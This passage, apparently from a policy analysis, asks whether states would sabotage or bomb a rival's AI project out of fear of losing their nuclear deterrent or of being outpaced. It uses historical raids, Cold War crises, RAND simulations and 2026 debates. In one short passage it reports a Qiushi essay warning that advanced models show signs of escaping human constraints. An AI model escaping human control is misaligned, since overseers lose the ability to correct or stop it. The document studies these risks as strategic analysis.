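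They also show that a successful raid may achieve little. The Belfer Center's *Preventing Proliferation Consequences and Alternatives to Using Military Force* lists nine attacks or campaigns between 1942 and the Syrian raid, and counts the targets as destroyed in six. But after the Osirak raid, Saddam expanded Iraq's nuclear work and hid it better, and some historians think the raid turned a hesitant pursuit of the bomb into a determined one.

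### What the statistics can say

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) built a data set of every occasion between 1941 and 2000 on which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that this was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target's government was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policies differed widely.

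The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter states from attacking. In an earlier working paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) described the underlying fear as a belief that the other state might use its nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Either possibility could worry a government even if its own deterrent was secure.

FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a database of attempts to check published research, records that a later team re-ran the code on the same data and got the same estimate for the effect of violent conflict. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether the theory is right.

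There are two reasons to doubt that the finding about retaliation applies to AI, where it would be alarming. First, none of the targets had nuclear weapons, so the study compares milder and harsher kinds of conventional retaliation. Second, it counts serious consideration of an attack together with actual attacks. Fear of the consequences might do little to stop leaders considering an attack but a great deal to stop them ordering one. Fuhrmann's own chapter has examples. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, partly because India feared condemnation. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's plants and, according to its defence secretary, William Perry, was prepared to risk a war. It settled for a deal, partly, Fuhrmann thinks, because of the military consequences of an attack.

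### States that doubted their own deterrent

None of these attackers was trying to preserve its own second-strike capability. Evidence of how states act when they fear losing that capability has to come from governments whose nuclear forces were vulnerable, or that had reason to think so.

In 1961 the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach America, and the United States knew this from its satellites. During the Berlin crisis that year, White House aides studied a small surprise strike to destroy the Soviet force. Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, later announced that even after a Soviet surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as it had been hit. Khrushchev responded by secretly sending medium-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to narrow the gap and partly to protect Fidel Castro's government. After that failed, the Soviet Union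 built missiles so quickly that by the early 1970s it had more intercontinental ones than the United States.

China's early force was weaker still. According to a 1962 American study that Burr published, its vulnerability might invite an American attack. China hid its missiles, dug tunnels for them and kept its arsenal small for decades. In October 1969, fearing a Soviet strike, its leaders left Beijing and put the armed forces on alert. The crisis created a danger of a preemptive attack or a mistake, but not of a preventive attack on Soviet laboratories.

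The Strategic Defense Initiative is probably the closest Cold War parallel to an AI project that frightens a rival. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed research into defences that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. Nobody knew whether it would work, and for years the only visible signs of it would be laboratories and tests. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused Reagan of trying to disarm the Soviet Union. The Soviets had the means for sabotage and plenty of spies in the West, but there is no sign that they tried to destroy the laboratories. Soviet scientists advised that cheap countermeasures would be enough. At a summit in Reykjavik in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would keep its research in the laboratory. Reagan refused, but Gorbachev still signed a treaty on shorter-range missiles the following year.

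Keir Lieber and Daryl Press revived the worry in *The End of MAD?* (2006), arguing that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", the ability to carry out a disarming strike on Russia or China. In their model of a surprise attack on Russian forces at peacetime readiness, the United States had a good chance of destroying every bomber base, submarine and land-based missile, even when they assumed less accurate or less reliable American weapons. They did not claim that a real attack would be certain to succeed, and critics replied that Russia could raise its readiness or launch on warning.

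The article caused anger in Moscow. Russia then fielded new mobile missiles and submarines, and in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several exotic weapons as an answer to American missile defences. China later dug more than 300 new missile silos, though analysts disagree about how far fear of a disarming strike explains them.

The governments with the best reasons to fear for their deterrents built up their forces, hid their weapons, negotiated or, in Khrushchev's case, gambled. None of these four or five cases involved a preventive attack. A state in this position has an unusually strong reason not to start a war, because its own forces are the least likely to survive it. Having years to respond and knowing roughly what to build also helped these states. If AI made a deterrent fail within months, this record of patient rebuilding would be less reassuring.

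### What did Kennedy fear in Cuba?

The best-documented dispute over motive concerns the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues treat it as a precedent for risking nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead, but it isn't clear that Kennedy thought the Soviets would gain one.

On 16 October 1962, the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy's advisers that the Joint Chiefs believed the Soviet missiles in Cuba would change the strategic balance substantially. McNamara thought they would not change it at all. The United States had roughly seventeen times as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union. Kennedy remarked that it made little difference whether the missile that killed you came from the Soviet Union or from ninety miles away.

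Kennedy had publicly warned Moscow against putting offensive weapons in Cuba. If he did nothing, allies would doubt his promises about Berlin, and voters would punish his party in the November 1962 elections. In a television interview that December, he said that the missiles would have changed the balance of power politically, or seemed to, and that "appearances contribute to reality".

There was some military case for acting against the missiles in Cuba. They could hit American bomber bases with very little warning, and they would have added a good deal to the force Moscow could launch in a first salvo. More might have followed. Even so, nobody in the room thought America was about to lose its ability to retaliate after a Soviet first strike; at most, its large nuclear advantage would shrink.

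The crisis is therefore better evidence for fear of dominance than for fear of disarmament. Kennedy later put the chance that the Soviet Union would go to war between one in three and even, far above the 5% or 10% in the illustrative rule. If he meant that, he took an enormous risk to avoid a loss that was mostly political. His advisers first leaned towards bombing the missile sites, but he chose a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to back down, and then secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

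He also underestimated the danger of the option he rejected. Soviet forces in Cuba had about a hundred tactical nuclear weapons that American intelligence did not know about, and they might have used them against an invasion after the air strikes. A government deciding whether to bomb a data centre would have a similarly unreliable estimate of r.

### Fear of decline in 1914 and 1941

The clear cases of a great power attacking out of fear of decline, such as Germany in 1914, date from before nuclear weapons. Russia was expanding its army and building railways towards its western border, and German generals expected it to be too strong to defeat by about 1917. The German foreign secretary later recalled that the army chief, Helmuth von Moltke, had urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a war while Germany could still win. When the assassination of the Austrian heir led to a crisis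 in July, Germany backed Austria knowing that a general war might follow.

Germany's industry was thriving, and the country was not falling behind economically overall. A few years earlier, the industrialist Hugo Stinnes had predicted that a little more peace would make Germany the economic master of Europe. Its chancellor worried about Russia's growing population and resources, but mainly because they would give Russia a larger army. Historians still argue over whether this fear caused the war or whether Germany's ambitions and other governments' blunders mattered more.

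The 1914 case fits Copeland's theory, but it does not show which of the two fears about AI would lead a state to attack. There were no nuclear weapons in 1914, so a country that lost military parity also lost its protection against conquest. The case is therefore consistent both with the view that only fear of disarmament is strong enough to cause an attack and with the view that fear of dominance is enough.

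Japan's motive for attacking the United States in 1941 was closer to purely economic. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July, the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect stopped selling it oil, most of which had come from America. Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister in October, warned the emperor's council that the armed forces would run out of fuel in about two years and that Japan would sink to a third-class nation if it did nothing. The United States wanted Japan to leave China in return for lifting the embargo, which would have meant giving up what its army had spent four years fighting for. Japan attacked even though the American economy was about five times the size of its own.

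Tojo and his colleagues went to war to avoid dependence and lost status, not because they expected an invasion, and many of them doubted that they could win a long war. This is the strongest historical evidence that such losses can be reason enough to attack. Three differences limit what it shows about AI. Japan faced a sudden cut-off of oil with a deadline, which is closer to a total embargo on chips than to a rival's faster growth. It also hoped to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, whereas a state that bombs a data centre gains only the rival's loss. Finally, the United States could not destroy Tokyo within an hour in 1941, as a nuclear-armed rival could destroy an attacker's capital today.

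### The Soviet Union gives way

In the 1980s the Soviet Union faced decline while it held one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Its economy had almost stopped growing. Its most senior soldier, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, warned publicly that computers and precise conventional weapons were changing war, and he told an American journalist that his country could not catch up without an economic revolution. Because the gap that worried him was in information technology, the Soviet case is one of the closest parallels to a state losing an AI race.

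The Soviet leadership cut its commitments. It withdrew from Afghanistan in 1989 and let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall without sending in troops. By the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had dissolved. The ruling party had lost its allies, its ideology, its territory and finally power, which is everything that leaders who fear a rival's dominance are afraid of losing.

The nuclear arsenal probably made this easier to accept. According to one of his aides, Gorbachev thought that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. A leader who believed that did not need a buffer of allied states to keep out invaders. Fearon's argument predicts that a declining nuclear power will behave this way.

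But Gorbachev was an unusual leader, and he did not foresee the collapse. He thought reform would save the system. Some of his colleagues saw the danger more clearly and tried to overthrow him in August 1991, but by then attacking another country could not have helped them. Attacking the United States would not have repaired the Soviet economy at any point in the decade. By contrast, a state that is losing an AI race might believe that one well-placed strike would erase its rival's lead.

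### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Many nuclear plants, like data centres, have civilian uses, but this has not always protected them from attack. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor under international inspection when it was bombed, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished power station at Bushehr during its war with Iran. The rest of the world did not depend on either site. A large data centre, however, may serve hospitals, banks and companies in dozens of countries, including the attacker's own, so an attack would harm more people and the other costs, c in the rule, would be higher.

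Israel also chose programmes with a single weak point. Fuhrmann observes that Iraq and Syria each had one crucial facility when Israel attacked, while Iran had half a dozen. An AI company can disperse its computers and copy its models, so an AI project looks more like Iran's nuclear programme than Iraq's. The raids that seemed to work therefore least resemble an attack on an AI project.

Another difference is that everyone agrees a country has crossed a threshold when it tests a nuclear weapon, and others can detect the test because it shakes the ground and leaves traces in the air. Governments still misjudge how close a country is to that point, as the Americans did with Baotou and Lanzhou. AI has no agreed equivalent. A laboratory could gradually hand most of its research over to its own systems, and a rival might not know when the project became dangerous. Such uncertainty kept Johnson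 cautious, but it could make a more frightened government attack early.

The American debate over whether to attack China's nuclear program lasted about four years. Johnson's first big study was ready more than a year before China's first nuclear test, and it calmed people, at least in the State Department. The build-ups that reassured Eisenhower and the Soviet leadership also took years. An intelligence explosion might not leave time for a similar reassessment or build-up.

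There are few cases, and none includes the most relevant event. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, calls part of his subject the history that never happened. He warns that good historians stress uncertainty and context, while policymakers want lessons. Nuclear deterrence may have kept Washington from attacking in 1954 and Moscow in 1969, or their leaders may never have been close to attacking. The closest case to a direct test is a minor incident in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona. The missiles missed, and Israel did not retaliate.

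## What do governments and players in policy exercises say they fear?

Officials recorded that Kennedy found the idea of a nuclear China intolerable, and the government later released the papers. If any government has debated attacking a rival's AI project, its records are still secret. The public evidence consists of official statements, proposals from analysts, simulated crises, and one war in which a country bombed data centres. Most of it points towards fear of dominance, but hardly any of it comes from people who were deciding whether to attack.

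### American fears of losing the lead

In January 2025 President Trump signed an order to protect America's "global AI dominance". That July the White House published *Winning the Race*, an action plan which argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan mentions nuclear weapons mainly as something AI might help others build. China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, traces the same aim of technological leadership back to Trump's first term.

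Export controls are better evidence of what a government fears than slogans are, because they cost American companies sales. When the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it said that China used them to develop weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), to speed up military decisions and to abuse human rights. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that America must keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. On the nuclear side, the administration worried that powerful computers would help China design nuclear weapons. America would not want China to have better warheads, but they would not remove its deterrent, because American submarines could still retaliate.

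Trump has since relaxed the controls. He let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. Two analysts quoted in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) think this threatens one of America's main advantages in AI, while supporters answer that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Both sides are arguing about who will lead the industry. A president who thought Chinese AI might soon disarm the United States would be unlikely to allow the sales.

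On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation lets a company with few chips copy abilities that cost its rivals a great deal to develop, so the accusation is partly about lost business. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) raises a military concern, warning that an adversary doesn't need to break into the Pentagon's systems if it can copy the public models they depend on. In both cases the fear is that America's lead will shrink.

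People outside the government describe the danger in similar terms. Daniel Remler of CNAS, in *Red Lines*, sorts the risks of Chinese AI into three groups:

- Military power, hacking and biological weapons.
- Censorship, surveillance, espionage and influence campaigns.
- Industrial dominance, and the dependence of other countries on Chinese technology.

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, told the Carnegie Endowment that Chinese control of the whole AI supply chain, from chips to applications, was a major concern. Anthropic, an American AI company with Chinese competitors, worries that the Chinese Communist Party will use AI to entrench authoritarian rule, hack foreign governments and strengthen its army.

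All this is good evidence that Americans who work on AI policy worry about dominance, but weak evidence about what would make the United States attack, because the country is ahead in AI and its government has so far responded with trade rules and warnings. It also has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals and a fleet of missile submarines, so it has less reason than almost any other country to fear for its deterrent.

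### A proposal to plan for strikes

Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, has considered what Washington should do if it fell behind. In his report for CNAS, *Superpowers and AGI*, he assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how that would change the competition between America and China. He takes no position on whether AGI will arrive.

Stokes describes five ways AGI could shift power between countries. It could speed up economic growth, give one country more influence over the world's information, or produce new military capabilities. It could also escape human control on a large scale, or have political effects that follow from the other changes. The first three resemble capabilities on Mueller's list in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, but Mueller treats defence against nuclear attack separately, while Stokes puts everything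 military under one heading. Stokes also co-wrote a report on AI and nuclear weapons, *Averting AI Armageddon*, so he had presumably thought about the subject when he gave it no heading of its own.

Stokes doubts that building AGI would automatically make either country dominant. Its owner would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, then turn the results into wealth and power, and this might sometimes fail. In the illustrative rule, such doubts lower q, the chance of the feared loss, and so weaken the case for an attack.

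Even so, he recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China gets there first. According to The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), he wants this because America leads by only a few months and China could make a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its work on robots. He wants the government to examine diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack and military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, including strikes before the system is finished. Planners would have to choose the targets and weapons and weigh the risk of a general war.

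Stokes considers bombing much riskier than cyberattacks. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", whereas bombing would cross "a major threshold" in relations between the two countries.

The trigger for action in Stokes's proposal is China getting close to AGI, with no requirement for signs that China can find American submarines or shoot down American missiles. That trigger fits a fear of economic or political domination, but a government that feared for its deterrent might also want to act early. At an online event in September, Stokes said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such action. Their answer would be better evidence of motive than the list of options is.

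The headlines made his proposal sound more definite than it was. Stokes, who no longer works for the government, asked officials only to study a strike. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told the press that striking data centres over what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness". Hu Xijin, a former editor of a Chinese state newspaper, threatened that China would answer with missiles on the American mainland, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」* (2026) ("Washington think tank urges the White House to 'consider a military strike on one place in China'"). Hu does not speak for Beijing, but a planner estimating r, the risk of nuclear war, would find it hard to ignore his threat.

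### Does Beijing think AGI is worth fighting over?

A government that does not expect AGI to decide the balance of power has little reason to attack a rival's AGI project. Most analysts think China's leaders are closer to this view than many people in Silicon Valley are. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, told a committee of Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) says they want AI as a general-purpose technology that the whole economy can use. The Wire China found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI, of the kind an advisory commission to the US Congress recommended for America in 2024.

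The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues instead that China wants both frontier breakthroughs and widespread use of AI, because breakthroughs give it control over its own technology and widespread use keeps the Party legitimate. It cites a 2018 Politburo session that treated frontier breakthroughs as a source of national power, local AGI programmes from 2020 onwards, and an August 2025 national plan with targets linked to AGI.

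Stokes finds some truth in each view. He looked at Chinese policy in four ways and concluded that it is a messy mixture. He thinks AGI is becoming more important in it but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. If he is right, Beijing probably expects to lose less to an American AGI than people in American debates commonly estimate, though its estimate could rise quickly.

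Fear of a rival's AI project might rise for economic reasons first. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* describes a discussion in which a speaker named Krejsa said that if he were Xi Jinping and heard what American laboratories say about transforming the economy, he would find even a slim American lead "nearly intolerable". The panel mostly did not respond to the point. This is an American's guess about a Chinese leader, so it shows what some people in Washington expect Xi to fear, not what he does fear. Such guesses still matter because an American government that expected sabotage might start to guard its data centres or plan its response.

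Fear is also hard to infer from Chinese policy documents, because they set out what China intends to build. A plan to put AI into every factory may come from ambition, worry about American export controls, or both.

### The fear that both governments discuss

Chinese official writing is more direct about losing control of AI. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published in November 2026 in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language about existential risk in a Chinese outlet this authoritative.

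The two governments have begun to talk about AI. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Progress has been modest. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials used talks in July to defend distillation as a standard technique. Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI again in Washington that September. Early that month, Stokes said the best he hoped for was that both sides would find the talks constructive.

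Unofficial talks have gone on for longer. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, describes meetings where Chinese and American scientists and policy experts discuss loss of control, AI-assisted hacking and biological risks. One participant writes that many experts on both sides share these concerns, whatever their politics.

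American legislators hear similar warnings. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought policymakers together in the Capitol to discuss misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and loss of control. According to the Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), they also discussed which warning signs would show that AI was becoming more general and autonomous. The organisers chose these topics, and their partner, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns about the dangers of AI, so the agenda is weak evidence of how legislators would have ranked their own fears.

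Loss of control is an easy fear for the American and Chinese governments to discuss, because neither has to accuse the other of planning to dominate it. The fear can also be convenient for China, which is behind in AI and would gain if the warnings persuaded America to slow down. The Qiushi essay may well be sincere, but it calls for governance, and nobody in these talks has publicly threatened to attack a careless project.

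### What happened in RAND's simulated crisis

RAND uses its *Day After AGI* exercises to explore how officials might react in an emergency. Participants act as advisers to the American president at a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots.

In the first part, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support. The players have to interpret both pieces of news and recommend a response.

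The players spent much of their time considering whether to believe the technical claims. Many advocated more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

Players who thought so recommended more aggressive action and were more willing to consider options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. They also thought there was little time, so their plans required the government to bypass its usual procedures. "Aggressive" is a broad term here and doesn't necessarily mean sabotage or missile strikes.

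The illustrative rule suggests that belief in a lasting lead should strengthen the economic motive for an attack more than the nuclear one. Suppose permanent economic eclipse counts as a loss of 20. If the rival's lead would last only two years, and leaders discount the future at 5% a year, the loss shrinks to about 2. An attack with a 50% chance of success would then prevent an expected loss of at most 1, while adding expected losses of 7. The nuclear motive depends less on how long the lead lasts, because a rival could carry out a disarming strike even during a two-year lead.

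The players also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to hold China back or speed America up, while those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Hendrycks and colleagues treat loss of control as a reason for sabotage, but in these runs the fear of it pushed players towards a deal. They may have been readier to deal because the uncontrolled AI could have been American.

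Two Moonshots doesn't show whether players feared disarmament or wider dominance, since a player could believe in a first-mover advantage for either reason. The second part also puts an American company at the threshold, so players have just learned that their own side may have won, unlike a government that expects to lose.

### Why Iran bombed data centres

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, The Star reported.

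These were not preventive attacks on an AI project. Amazon's centres in the Gulf rent computing power to businesses and governments, and neither host country was about to produce an AI that could overpower Iran. Iran was already at war, so it did not have to decide whether a future danger was worth starting one. It may have had several ordinary wartime aims, such as disrupting computing that its enemies use, hurting an American company, and making it riskier to host American forces. The choice of target alone doesn't show which mattered most.

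Iran also wasn't trying to protect its second-strike capability, because it had no nuclear weapons. The attacks show that a large commercial data centre is an exposed target and that a government is willing to attack one in wartime. But they provide almost no evidence about whether a nuclear power would bomb a data centre on another nuclear power's soil in peacetime, or what it would fear if it did.

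### What officials may be keeping to themselves

Governments have good reasons not to admit publicly that they fear being disarmed. A deterrent works only if rivals believe in it, so a president who admitted that AI might soon expose his submarines would make his threats less convincing. The frankest American statements about a surprise Soviet attack were in secret papers like *NSC 68*. Public silence about AI and second-strike capability is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that governments don't have this fear.

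But some governments do complain in public. In May 2025 China and Russia issued a joint statement calling Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, deeply destabilising. They objected that it ignored the link between offensive and defensive weapons; they fear a shield could make retaliation useless. Both governments evidently worry about their deterrents and will say so when it serves their interests. Their complaint had little to do with who reaches AGI first, though the two concerns would become linked if AI made interceptors as cheap as Pimpale expects.

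Talk of dominance has the opposite problem, because it helps people who want money or lighter regulation. An AI company can cite the need to beat China when it asks for subsidies, and a general can do the same when asking for new drones. The official reasons for a policy may also leave out what its makers had in mind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* relays a report that Jason Matheny, who had once researched existential risk at Oxford, was among the people behind the 2022 chip controls. The administration justified the controls by citing China's military and its human rights record. Transformer adds that senior officials became increasingly concerned about AGI itself once ChatGPT came out, a month after the controls.

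Players in exercises have less reason to posture than governments do, but they won't have to live with the results of their decisions. Real advisers can also be more warlike than the leader who decides, as Kennedy's were at first during the Cuban missile crisis. But a leader in a real crisis might be more frightened than anyone playing an exercise in Washington.

A small change to an exercise like Two Moonshots would provide better evidence. The organisers could tell half of the groups that American submarines will certainly remain hidden and able to fire, and the other half that China's AI may be able to find them. If both halves recommended sabotage about equally often, fear of losing the deterrent would explain little of the support for it. The organisers could then reverse the roles and ask Chinese experts to advise a Chinese leader whose country is a year behind in AI.

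## How does the motive change when a state would attack and what it would hit?

Stokes wants American officials to work out what intelligence would justify acting against a Chinese AGI project. That would depend on what they feared. Officials who feared for America's submarines would watch the Chinese navy. They would probably become alarmed years later than officials who feared for America's place in the world and so watched Chinese data centres.

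### Signs that the deterrent is in danger

A government that fears for its deterrent might see underwater drones gathering along its submarines' routes to the open sea. Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst, writes in Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* that Chinese analysts have discussed using large groups of drones to track American missile submarines in narrow waters. The government might also see large numbers of interceptors going into orbit, or it might find hostile code in its nuclear command network.

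Most of these signs are quite specific, since hardly anyone would put thousands of interceptors into orbit for a civilian purpose. But the signs appear late. A navy can trail submarines with drones only after someone has trained the AI, designed the sensors, and built and deployed the drones. By then, destroying the data centre where the work began would not remove the drones or the designs.

Intrusion into nuclear command is the least dependable sign. A government might not find the intruder's code until years after it arrived, or until an order fails to get through. Finding it wouldn't prove that the rival meant to disable anything, because a spy who only wants to listen may need much the same access.

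A navy that catches a drone following one of its submarines still doesn't know whether the rival can follow all of them. Rehman expects AI to speed up the contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them, with advantages that may be brief and hard to judge at the time. He thinks this uncertainty could start an arms race but could also make a first strike less tempting.

### Signs that the rival is pulling ahead

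A government that fears wider dominance would worry about a rival's general progress long before that progress produced any particular weapon. It can try to estimate how much computing power the rival has, how much of the rival's AI research is already done by AI, and how large the rival's lead is.

Computing power is the easiest of these to see. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the data centres behind leading models are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. But the number of chips is only a rough guide to progress. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model cost much less and needed less infrastructure than leading American models, and it surprised senior American officials. Arnold thinks governments should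 also watch for better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which satellites cannot photograph.

A state can just as easily make the opposite mistake and take a civilian project for a threat. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service while Washington believes they are for a dash to superintelligence. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage doubts that outside observers could tell whether a rival is using its computers for civilian or military work. In another chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that civilian and military AI are virtually indistinguishable, so a state can easily pass off military development as commercial.

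Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. This would help a government that feared for its army or nuclear weapons, but it would do little for one that feared being overtaken economically, because that threat would come from civilian AI.

The size of the lead is even harder to use as a trigger for an attack. Wildeford and Delaney observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China stayed only about six months behind America between 2022 and 2025, with no sudden jump. After three years of such a steady gap, the trailing government would have to decide whether falling seven months behind was an emergency.

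### How far has automated research gone?

Proponents of MAIM focus most on automated AI research because they think it could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Hendrycks and Khoja call this an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development rather than AI that helps human researchers.

AI companies are approaching that point gradually. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff who wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write whole files. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved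 writing the code that serves models to users.

A state would find it hard to set a threshold for attack using these numbers. If a foreign government had decided to act once AI could do half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, OpenAI would cross that threshold around the end of 2026 at the same rate of improvement, with no visible sign on the day. If the government had instead measured the monitoring of training runs, OpenAI would already have crossed the threshold, while for the code that serves models it would still be far short.

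A company could keep approaching the "fully autonomous" threshold without ever crossing it, so the threshold is less sharp than it sounds. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development. The company could keep saying so as long as a few people were nominally in charge.

METR, an organisation that specialises in testing AI, found that models' research abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR tested public models, but a foreign intelligence service would have to assess unreleased ones, probably without being able to use them.

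OpenAI published its figures voluntarily, and a company that expected a high figure to bring an attack would have good reason to stop publishing. Outsiders would then have to rely on spies and on what insiders let slip. *Research acceleration: the view inside OpenAI* quotes a staff member who warned that by default only a few laboratories will be able to see AI improving itself. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped the industry would slow down and called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A foreign analyst could take that as evidence that OpenAI was close to something dangerous, or as an appeal for rules that would bind its competitors too.

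### Too early or too late

A government can attack a rival's AI project early, on weak evidence, or wait for stronger evidence and risk attacking too late to succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten large AI programmes will lead to a serious threat, and that 90% of the threatening programmes and 40% of the harmless ones place a huge order for chips. Seeing such an order would raise the estimated chance of a threat from 10% to 20%. If drones trail submarines in 60% of the threatening cases and only 2% of the harmless ones, seeing the drones alone would raise it from 10% to about 77%.

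Under the illustrative rule, a government that fears dominance needs a 70% chance of economic eclipse to justify an attack, and a chip order indicates a much lower chance than that. A government that fears for its deterrent needs only 17.5%, so it could in principle attack on the basis of the chip order alone. But four times out of five, it would be attacking a harmless programme, in an industry that mostly serves civilians.

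Arnold expects governments to err in both directions. They may attack a harmless project, or miss a new model design until the rival has superintelligence. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on leading models, each somewhat spread out, and doubts that intelligence services could follow them all. Closer surveillance also has risks. If a spy copies a laboratory's plans to measure its progress, the spy's country can also use them to catch up, and the laboratory's government won't know which purpose the spy had in mind.

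Arnold also describes a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack as superintelligence gets near, and so decides to attack first. This is a familiar danger with nuclear weapons, because a first strike can destroy the missiles that would otherwise hit the attacker. The reason to strike first is weaker with AI. Wrecking a rival's data centres would prevent it from winning the race, but it would still have the missiles and hackers to wreck the attacker's data centres in return.

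The political scientist Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear facilities with Fuhrmann, thinks the main danger is uncertainty. In her chapter of a collection she wrote with colleagues, she argues that states miscalculate when they cannot tell what their rivals can do or where they draw their red lines, and she points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. A long approach to AGI would prolong that uncertainty, so she thinks a faster race could be safer if it were open enough for governments to follow each other's progress, for instance through published test results and estimates of computing power. She also thinks AGI itself might help leaders foresee how a rival would react in a crisis.

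Her argument depends on openness at least as much as on speed, and she admits that a state which reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. She also allows 15 to 30 years for full AGI, which looks long compared with OpenAI's figures. Brundage fears that a fast race will lead companies to cut corners on safety. If faster development shortened the period of uncertainty, a government that feared dominance would have less time to misread its rival's data centres, but one that feared for its deterrent would have less time to build decoys and submarines.

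### Can a vague red line deter anyone?

States that threaten sabotage under MAIM need to know roughly when to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven points. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, sensors detect it before it arrives, and the victim knows whom to hit back. The victim's weapons would probably survive and reach their targets, and they would not launch on their own. Both sides also understand all this.

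They think MAIM lacks an obvious red line and has poor visibility, uncertain attribution and little shared understanding, and they doubt that it meets the other conditions for deterrence. Without a red line, a rival could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seemed worth a war. They add that governments regard training an AI as normal and legitimate, but firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable.

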